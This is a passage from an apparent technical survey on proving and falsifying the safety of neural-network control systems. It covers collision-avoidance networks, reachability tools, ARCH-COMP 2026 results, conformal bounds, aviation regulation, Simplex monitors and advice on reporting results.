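The failures at the fastest descents provide little information about the networks. At -28.5 feet per second, no network could pass the test, even if the pilot accelerated upwards at g/3, the strongest response allowed, from the first second. Over two seconds, the descent would reduce the gap by 57 feet and the acceleration would add back 21.5, so even a gap of 133 feet would shrink to 97.5. At -25.5, the same calculation gives a remaining gap of 99.5 feet for a pilot who starts at the closest position.

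The aircraft can break the requirement without nearly colliding. They start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation and still have 15 seconds left when the test ends.

### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues obtained both proofs and counterexamples for ACAS Xu, which advises turns rather than climbs. They analysed ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, using five of the system's 45 networks, with a new advisory every two seconds. Each encounter started from a range of positions, for example 5,000 feet either way in one direction and 200 feet either way in the other.

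The tools often couldn't handle the formulas that convert two aircraft positions into the distance and angles the network takes as input, so the researchers added these quantities to the plant as extra state variables with their own differential equations. The tools NNV and nnenum used star sets to prove all ten encounters safe. In the seven where the intruder approaches from the side, the interval-based method of Clavière and colleagues had verified only 75% of the area.

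Bak and Tran started from the near-collisions and worked backwards. Because they rounded the state to a grid, each network had only finitely many possible inputs. They could run the network on each grid point and check whether its advice led towards the collision, instead of bounding its output over a set. When this produced a dangerous encounter, they made the grid finer until they found runs in which the original, unrounded system also failed.

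These failures are consistent with the ten proofs. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose their encounters to compare verification methods, and they say these encounters don't cover the whole state space. A reader who saw only the ten proofs could easily have concluded that the system was safe.

By working backwards, Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system is safe for a restricted range of speeds. The method is so effective here because it skips the vast majority of encounters, in which the aircraft never come close.

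### Discarding safe groups of runs

Enclosures can also narrow a search over sequences of decisions. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2019) uses a reachability algorithm to limit the states its search must consider. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) bounds the robustness value for whole groups of runs and discards the groups that are certain to be safe.

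Their controllers are ordinary programs rather than neural networks. At each step the program takes one of k branches, so there are kᴴ possible branch sequences over H steps. The engine controller in their tests has four branches, which gives about a million sequences over ten steps.

RampoNN first computes the range of commands that each branch can produce. It then builds the sequences one decision at a time. For each partial sequence, it computes an interval containing the robustness value of every run that begins that way. If the whole interval is above zero, the runs are all safe, and RampoNN discards the sequence and all its continuations. If the whole interval is below zero, the runs all fail. If the interval contains zero, RampoNN adds another decision and recomputes the interval. S-TaLiRo then searches the full-length sequences that remain undecided.

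RampoNN computes these intervals with two neural networks, one that imitates the plant and another that calculates the robustness value. Both replace ReLUs with Bernstein polynomials, which are convenient because their values always lie between their smallest and largest coefficients.

RampoNN was tested on two problems. In one, a program controls the valves of a water tank, and the level must stay at or below 8 for 30 seconds. In the other, a car must stay below 100 miles per hour or its engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute, also for 30 seconds. Each tool had three hours per run. S-TaLiRo, used by itself, ran out of time without finding the failures that took many decisions to develop. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks did no better, because its loose bounds left almost every group undecided. An earlier tool that searched the sequences without reachability analysis finished, but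 found fewer failures.

The abstract reports a speed-up of "up to 98.27%". If this means a reduction in running time, RampoNN was about 58 times faster in the best case.

The researchers also used RampoNN to repair an engine controller. It found a failure in the first version in 40 seconds. They added a branch that took over at high speed, and RampoNN found a new failure in the switch to that branch in about a minute. After another correction, it found no failures in a 17-minute analysis. RampoNN proved most of the sequences safe, but S-TaLiRo had to search the few it left undecided, so the result isn't a complete proof.

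Discarding a group is justified only if the plant model is accurate enough. Tsujio and colleagues assume they are given the model and a limit on its error at each step, and they enlarge the sets by that amount. They trained their models on simulations, which gives an average error but not a guaranteed maximum. If the true error exceeds the limit, RampoNN may discard a group that contains a failure.

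The bounds are also looser than the paper suggests. For the largest engine model, the text describes the computed set as 19% larger than the range found by sampling, but according to the volumes listed in the paper, it is about 20 times as large.

### Reachability on a fitted model

FReaK needs no limit on the model's error, because it trusts only runs of the original system. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, fit a linear model to a few simulations by adding extra variables to the state. A small example shows why this can work for a nonlinear plant. Suppose that

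x' = 0.5x and y' = 0.5y + x².

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. If we add a third variable z = x², the equations become

x' = 0.5x, y' = 0.5y + z and z' = 0.25z,

which are all linear. Most plants would need infinitely many extra variables for an exact result, so FReaK uses a limited number and accepts an approximation.

Reachable sets are much easier to compute for a linear model. FReaK combines them with the requirement in an optimisation problem, which it solves to find the run with the lowest robustness value that the model allows. It then simulates the original system with the same starting state and input. If this run violates the requirement, the search ends. Otherwise, FReaK adds the run to its data, fits a new model and repeats the process.

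FReaK needed fewer simulations on average than every competing tool on 16 of 19 benchmarks from the 2022 competition. It also reliably falsified three benchmarks that no other tool had falsified consistently.

However, much of the computation shifts from simulation to optimisation. The optimisation problem contains yes-or-no variables, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with their number. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies this optimisation step as the bottleneck.

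FReaK's reachable sets describe the fitted model, so they can't prove that the original system is safe. Like other guided searches, FReaK can also miss the spike in controller B. If the first simulations all miss it, their data fit x' = 0.5x perfectly, and FReaK uses that model to direct its search to -1 and 1.

### Steering a run towards a chosen state

An engineer may want to know whether the system can reach a particular dangerous state. Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) address this question in *NExG* by learning how a change in the starting state affects a later state. For controller A, the state after two periods is a quarter of the starting state. To move that later state by 0.1, we must move the starting state by 0.4. The relationship is more complicated for most systems, so they train a neural network to predict the required change.

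The search begins with an ordinary simulation and a target in the unsafe region. The network predicts how to change the starting state so that the run ends slightly closer to the target. After one or more changes, the tool simulates from the new starting state to correct accumulated error, then continues. If the predictions were exact and each round halved the distance, seven rounds would reduce it from 1 to below 0.01.

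*NExG* proves that the search still gets close to the target when the predictions are slightly wrong. The proof assumes that the search may use any starting state, but in practice the search must stay inside the initial set. The proof also assumes that two different starts never lead to the same later state. Controller B breaks this assumption, because starts of 1 and about 0.7905 both lead to 0.5. The researchers warn that the method can fail badly if the system is chaotic or the predictions are poor.

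*NExG* tests its method on 20 neural-network control systems with up to six state variables, including four cruise controllers. It reports finding counterexamples with larger margins than S-TaLiRo's, in far fewer iterations. Training the method's network took 440 simulations for each system, more than many searches need in total. The method makes more sense for an engineer who wants to try many targets or requirements on the same system, since the trained network works for all of them.

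### Proofs completed by statistics

When a controller relies on a camera, an engineer can use test data to estimate how large the camera-based component's errors may be, and use reachability analysis to check the rest of the system.

Conformal prediction is a simple way to turn such data into a bound. Suppose an engineer makes 99 test runs and records the largest perception error in each. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This holds for any error distribution. The reachability tool then treats the perception error as a disturbance that can take any value within this bound at every step.

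A single bound can be too cautious if the camera works well in most places and badly in a few. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions with separate bounds. To keep the overall probability of exceeding a bound below 5%, the method splits this 5% among the regions, so each of five regions could have 1%, for example. An optimisation algorithm places the boundaries between regions.

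The first test is Mountain Car, in which a simulated car with a weak engine has to roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. One neural network estimates the car's position from a camera image, and another controls the engine. The researchers blurred the images to make the task harder, then simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the error bounds and 2,000 to test them.

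Their second test is a small racing car taking a corner. The car uses a neural network to interpret LiDAR readings and a conventional controller to steer. The table compares the seven-region result for Mountain Car and the nine-region result for the racing car with those of an earlier method, whose bounds depend on time instead of position. For each problem, the table shows the version of the earlier method that gave the smallest reachable sets.

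| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, using the regions made the reachable sets 21% smaller, but the analysis took five times as long. A reachable set that overlaps several regions has to be analysed separately for each one, so the number of cases grows quickly. For the racing car, the total size of the sets shrank by almost nothing, although the proved distance to the nearest wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres.

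Geng and colleagues also limit the number of cases by merging similar ones, which makes the enclosure larger. Allowing at most 100 cases per step instead of 300 halved the racing car's verification time without reducing the proved distance to the wall. With a limit of 25, the proved distance fell to 9 centimetres.

Reachability analysis proves that every run stays inside the computed sets as long as the perception errors stay within their bounds. Conformal prediction shows that the errors in a new run stay within those bounds with a probability of at least 95%. Together, they guarantee that at least 95% of runs stay inside the sets, on average over the random choice of calibration data. A run that leaves the sets may still be safe, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

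This is much weaker than an ordinary proof because it doesn't cover every starting state. The uncovered 5% could all lie in one small part of the initial set, and a car that always started there might fail every time.

The 95% is also a weaker guarantee than plain testing could provide. If all 1,500 calibration runs had met the requirement, the rule of three would limit the probability of failure to 0.20%, without any reachability analysis. The combined method has the advantage of covering every sequence of errors within the bounds, including sequences that never occurred in the tests. The proof therefore still holds if the errors occur in a different order but are no larger.

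If the errors become larger, the proof no longer applies. In Mountain Car, the researchers trained the perception network on sharp images and calculated the bounds from blurred ones. The bounds allow for only that amount of blur, so anyone using the controller with a dirtier lens would have to collect new runs and repeat the analysis.

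## Why testing remains common, and how to choose a method

At ARCH-COMP 2026, reachability tools settled most of the problems they were given, but those problems are much smaller than many of the systems engineers have to check. This is one reason testing remains common. Others include missing equations, awkward requirements and the effort of setting up a proof.

### The record of the proof tools

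The competition's 12 problems for neural-network controllers make 23 instances, because some problems have several controllers or starting speeds. Counting the verdicts that Sasaki and colleagues list for each tool gives these totals:

| Tool | Instances | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
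| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

One of CORA's 14 proofs, for CartPole, covers only a smaller initial set. JuliaReach's total omits the ordinary navigation controller, which its team says the tool can't verify. The immrax results apply to a loop whose controller updates continuously.

At least one tool settled 21 of the 23 instances for the full initial set, leaving only CartPole and spacecraft docking open. This is a good record, but it includes eight variants of VerticalCAS, each of which the tools settled in under half a second. Of the other 15 instances, CORA verified 11, falsified 2 and left 2 open.

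The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The controller in the airplane problem has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6). Every complete proof covered at most 50 decisions and an initial set with at most six uncertain values.

Little has changed since the previous year, when five tools took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). NNV did not return in 2026, and the other four tools reached essentially the same verdicts as before on the same 12 problems. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on the cart with a ReLU controller (TORA), and from 16 to 7 seconds on the unicycle. Some of this gain may only recover speed that the old code had lost because of changes to the Julia compiler.

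The problems have also stayed the same for three competitions, so the teams have had plenty of time to tune their settings. An engineer with a new controller should expect a lower success rate.

### Effort on the double pendulum

The double pendulum has two rods joined end to end, with motors that turn them. Both angles and both speeds start between 1 and 1.3. JuliaReach took 825 seconds to prove that one controller keeps all four values between -1.7 and 2 for 1 second, and it had to split the initial set into 72 pieces. It took 0.4 seconds to show that another controller leaves the range from -1.5 to 1.5, by following a single run that started with all four values at 1.3.

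The proof therefore took about 2,100 times as long as finding the counterexample. For CROWN-Reach, the proof took 57 times as long (67 seconds versus 1.2). CORA also found a counterexample but couldn't complete the proof.

These numbers don't show which controller is better, because the competition tested each one only against its own requirement. The controller that passed, which the organisers call "less robust", may rise 0.7 above the highest starting value. The one that failed, which they call "more robust", may rise only 0.2, although it has to stay within its limits for only 0.4 seconds.

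Such comparisons can't be entirely fair, because only proof can succeed when a requirement holds and only falsification can succeed when it fails. The 0.4 seconds also excludes the time the team spent deciding where to start. On easier systems the difference can be very small. For VerticalCAS at a starting climb rate of -22.5 feet per second, CORA took 0.13 seconds to prove one pilot strategy safe and 0.06 seconds to show that another fails.

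### Reasons to test, and what proof offers in reply

Engineers often have a model they can run but no equations to give to a proof tool. The competition's cruise control problem has six short equations for its plant. But in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) examined a Simulink model of cruise control with a learned controller. The model has 591 blocks, nested up to nine levels deep. By their count, 211 contribute to the system's core function, while many of the others only format or display signals. Translating such a model into equations takes time, and every simplification makes the proof less relevant to the original model.

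Testing doesn't require translating the system into equations, but it can miss rare failures. Even if 1,500 random runs all pass, the system could still fail in 0.20% of cases. If a failure would be serious, it may be worth writing equations for at least the part of the system that could cause it.

Size is a harder obstacle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for systems that contain foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. The researchers, one of whom helped develop NNV, acknowledge that formal verification scales badly when applied directly to such models and that it is difficult to write a precise specification for an open-ended component.

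Many safety-critical controllers are small enough to verify, though. Each VerticalCAS network has only 100 hidden neurons. CORA completed 11 of its 13 proofs for full initial sets in less than 10 seconds each. For controllers of this size, a proof can take less computing time than a thorough search, once someone has found suitable settings.

Some requirements are also better suited to simulation. A pacemaker model in the falsification category that Khandait and colleagues describe must produce 8 to 15 paces in 10 seconds. Whenever the throttle angle goes from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or back, within 0.05 seconds, a fuel controller must keep the error in the air-fuel mixture below 0.008 from 1 to 5 seconds afterward. A falsification tool can check either condition on a finished run. Most of the proof tools' problems are about whether the state avoids or reaches a fixed region.

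An engineer can sometimes simplify a complicated requirement by adding a state variable. If the new variable counts paces, the states above the upper limit form an ordinary region to avoid. But extra variables make the enclosure harder to compute, and a variable that jumps at each pace requires a tool that supports jumps.

Testing is also useful because a counterexample helps an engineer debug the controller. They can replay the run, find where the controller made a bad decision, change the controller and repeat the test. An "unknown" verdict from a proof tool gives them no failing run to study. Neither does a search that finds nothing, and unlike a proof, such a search can't rule out a failure.

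### Learned controllers and the cost of testing

Testing usually takes less work to set up because the simulator already exists. But Yusuf and Gaaloul found that searches can take much longer when the controller is learned. They used the falsification tool S-TaLiRo on three systems (a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a steam condenser), each with a conventional controller and one trained by reinforcement learning. They checked eight requirements, with 30 searches per requirement and up to 300 simulations per search.

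With the conventional controllers, S-TaLiRo broke seven of the eight requirements, and an average of 26.25 of the 30 searches succeeded. With the learned controllers, it broke five, and the average was 18.25. (A table in the same paper gives six requirements rather than five for the same training algorithm.)

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that the tool is less effective at finding faults in learned controllers. This doesn't follow from the number of broken requirements, because the learned controllers may meet more of them. Nobody knows how many of the requirements that the tool failed to break have counterexamples. A fair test of the tool would need controllers with known defects, like the networks with planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

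The steam condenser provides better evidence, since S-TaLiRo found violations for every controller:

| Controller | Successful searches out of 30 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 30 | 0.2 s |
| Learned, A2C | 29 | 70.2 s |
| Learned, DDPG | 26 | 59.4 s |
| Learned, TD3 | 25 | 80.4 s |
| Learned, PPO | 24 | 85.6 s |

The four names refer to different reinforcement-learning algorithms. The searches took roughly 300 to 430 times as long with the learned controllers. This could be because their failures are rarer, because each simulation is slower, or both, and the times alone don't show which. An engineer who replaces a conventional controller with a learned one shouldn't assume the same testing time will be enough.

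### Practice in cars and aviation

Companies take part in research on both methods, but we can learn little from this about how they approve products. Khandait has a co-author at Toyota's North American research division, and Zheng has one at TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops self-driving software. Neither paper describes the safety evidence for a production vehicle.

For cars, the main standard on this subject is ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor misreads a scene. Yusuf and Gaaloul call compliance mandatory, although an ISO standard is binding only where a law or contract requires it. The standard doesn't prescribe one method, so manufacturers can combine analysis, simulation, track tests and road tests to find hazardous situations and reduce the number that remain unknown. Falsification fits this aim well because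 it looks for situations nobody has thought of.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) gives more detail in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The evidence it expects for an AI-based system includes defined requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing and performance monitoring. EASA suggests asking whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the developer verified that the model is robust and works on new data. The amount of evidence should match the risk and how much people rely on the system.

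A developer could answer these questions with search results or proofs. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, run jointly with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can help to show that a model is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The project deliberately recommends no specific tools. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) confirms that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

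EASA also says that an AI-based tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal approval, known as qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This matters for falsifiers that use a language model, because anyone can check a counterexample by replaying it, but a report that none was found can't be checked this way.

The rules are still unfinished. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, with comments due by 12 August. Adding reinforcement learning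 matters for controllers because developers often train them that way. EASA already applies its earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for each project.

An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is also late. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), told a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in August 2025 that they aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document, ED-324, as a draft, with a new publication target of 31 December 2026. For now, a developer has to agree with the authority on what evidence is enough.

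Research projects that use real hardware often combine several methods. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris, with 20 formal requirements. The researchers on the project proved some properties in advance, added monitors to check others during operation, and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults that the researchers introduced deliberately. The physical tests also showed that the hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed to hold in simulation.

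### A procedure for choosing

The following steps start with the cheapest check. The numbers describe what the tools managed in 2026 and may soon be out of date.

1. Simulate first. Try the corners of the initial set, then run a guided search, and keep part of the budget for random runs. A confirmed counterexample settles the question for this version of the controller.
2. See whether the plant's equations and the network's weights are available. If not, continue with testing. If only one component lacks equations, such as a camera, estimate its largest errors from data and try to prove the rest of the system safe for all errors up to that size.
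3. Count the neurons. With up to about a thousand in an ordinary feedforward network, try a reachability tool. If the network is far larger, look for a smaller component that could keep the system safe by itself.
4. Count the uncertain starting values, rather than all the state variables. A complete proof is realistic with up to about six. With more, splitting soon takes too many pieces, so it may be better to work backwards from the unsafe region.
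5. Divide the time limit by the control period to get the number of decisions. Forward reachability is a reasonable choice for up to about 50. For hundreds of decisions, or no time limit, look for an invariant or a certificate.
6. Use the cost of failure to decide what to do if the proof doesn't succeed. If failures are cheap, a bound from random testing may be enough. If they could kill someone, treat "unknown" as a reason to change the controller, restrict where it operates or add a backup.

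The last step depends on how rare failures have to be. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion runs would take about 3 billion random runs without a failure. At ten simulations per second, that is about nine and a half years on one computer. A thousand computers would cut this to three or four days, but the result would still depend on how realistic the simulator and the test conditions were.

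The limits in the procedure also interact. A system with two uncertain values and 100 decisions may be easier to verify than one with six values and 50 decisions. A strongly stabilising controller like controller A shrinks the reachable set in every period, which leaves more room for error in the enclosure. A reachability tool is therefore worth trying on a system slightly beyond these limits, as long as the attempt takes little effort.

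### A small collision-avoidance network

VerticalCAS meets every condition for a proof. Its equations are simple, its networks are small and the test lasts only ten decisions. A collision could kill hundreds of people, so a search that found no failures wouldn't be enough.

The competition's version, however, uses only four exact starting climb rates, so a proof at -19.5 feet per second doesn't cover -20. An engineer should replace these values with narrow ranges that together cover every climb rate in normal use. This raises the number of uncertain starting values from one to two, which the tools can easily handle. If a range leads to two different advisories, the tool has to split the range or follow both possibilities.

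The proof must also cover every permitted pilot response. In some starting states, no advisory could keep the aircraft far enough apart. The engineer can exclude these states from the initial set only if another safeguard, such as an earlier warning, prevents them.

Flight tests would still be needed to check the assumptions about how quickly and strongly pilots respond. The system only advises the pilot, so it probably belongs to EASA's Level 1 (AI that assists people), for which the agency's guidance is more mature than for advanced automation.

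### A camera-based driving system

A complete driving system fails the second step because nobody has equations for what its cameras will see, so the main evidence has to come from testing. The team can use a guided search in a simulator to look for dangerous combinations of traffic, weather and timing, and random tests based on recorded journeys to estimate how often failures occur. It should then repeat the worst cases on a track.

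Proof can still cover parts of the system. Suppose the car's estimate of the distance to an obstacle is never more than 5 metres too high. A reachability tool could then check whether the braking controller stops the car in time for every error up to 5 metres. The proof wouldn't apply, though, if the camera missed the obstacle.

Zheng and colleagues argue that, along with a label such as "pedestrian", the perception software should report how uncertain the detection is, where and when it applies, and under what conditions it is reliable. If those conditions don't hold, the software should return "unknown" so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously, for instance by slowing down. This only helps if the software can detect when they don't hold, and that ability also needs testing.

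### A large learned robot policy

Some robots use a single large network, called a policy, to turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements. Such a network can have billions of weights, and a requirement like "tidy the table safely" is hard to express as a formula, so proving that the whole policy is safe in closed loop isn't realistic with the tools of 2026.

The engineer can instead limit what the policy can do. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches the policy and switches to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. The engineer then has to prove that the monitor always switches early enough for that controller to keep the system safe.

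This works even for controller B. Suppose a monitor calculates the next state, x + u, before the machine carries out a command. If the next state is between -1 and 1, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, it uses controller A's command, -0.5x. At x = 0.80, controller B's command would take the state to 2.4, so the monitor uses -0.4 instead, and the next state is 0.4.

If x is between -1 and 1, an accepted command keeps it there by definition, and controller A's command takes it to 0.5x. The state therefore stays between -1 and 1 forever, whatever the learned controller does. This one-line proof would still hold if a network with billions of weights replaced controller B.

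The guarantee depends on measuring the state accurately. If the measurement could be wrong by up to 0.1, the monitor might allow a next state of 1.1. By the same argument, |x| would never exceed 1.1, which is still far below the limit of 2. For a real robot, getting reliable measurements can be the hardest part. In one project that Farrell and colleagues describe, a monitor checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse. A robot in a home would have to measure that distance with its own sensors.

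Choosing the backup can be difficult too, because stopping isn't always safe. A walking robot may fall if it stops, and an arm may be holding something heavy over a person. The monitor also doesn't make the policy good at its task. A robot that keeps triggering the backup may be safe but useless, so the engineer still needs ordinary tests to measure how well the policy performs.

### Reporting a result

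A reader can judge a result only if the report describes exactly what someone checked. These seven items cover both methods:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Equations or simulator version, control period, disturbances, and whether the controller holds its output between decisions |
| Initial set | The range of every starting value, including any reduction made to obtain a proof |
| Input form | The range of each signal, the number of control points and the rule for filling in the values between them |
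| Time limit | The duration of each run and the number of decisions |
| Budget | For a search, the number of simulations and trials, and how many runs were random; for a proof, the running time and number of pieces |
| Verdict | Counterexample found, none found, verified or unknown, with the complete input for any counterexample |
| Tool version | The version and settings of the tool, solver and any language model |

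A tool's version matters even when its name stays the same. GLLMPro's developers report using the language model gpt-5-2025-08-07 with low reasoning effort. If the provider withdraws that model, nobody can repeat the search exactly, although the saved counterexamples will still work.

A report on an unsuccessful search for controller B could read: "We used the model x' = x + u, with no disturbances. We ran the controller for 20 decisions from each of 500 starting states, chosen uniformly at random between -1 and 1, and found no counterexample. The failing share is at most 0.60%, at 95% confidence." All of this could be true even though the controller is unsafe, because the report doesn't claim that it is safe.

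The most common overstatement to watch for is "no failures found" reported as "safe". Others are harder to notice:

- A claim that a controller is "verified" without its initial set may rest on a tiny part of the intended range, as with CORA and CartPole.
- A bound on the failing share means little if it comes from guided runs.
- A proof about a single pass through the network doesn't show that the whole feedback loop is safe.
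- A high success rate may come from many easy variants of one problem.
- A claim that a system is unsafe needs an input that other people can replay.
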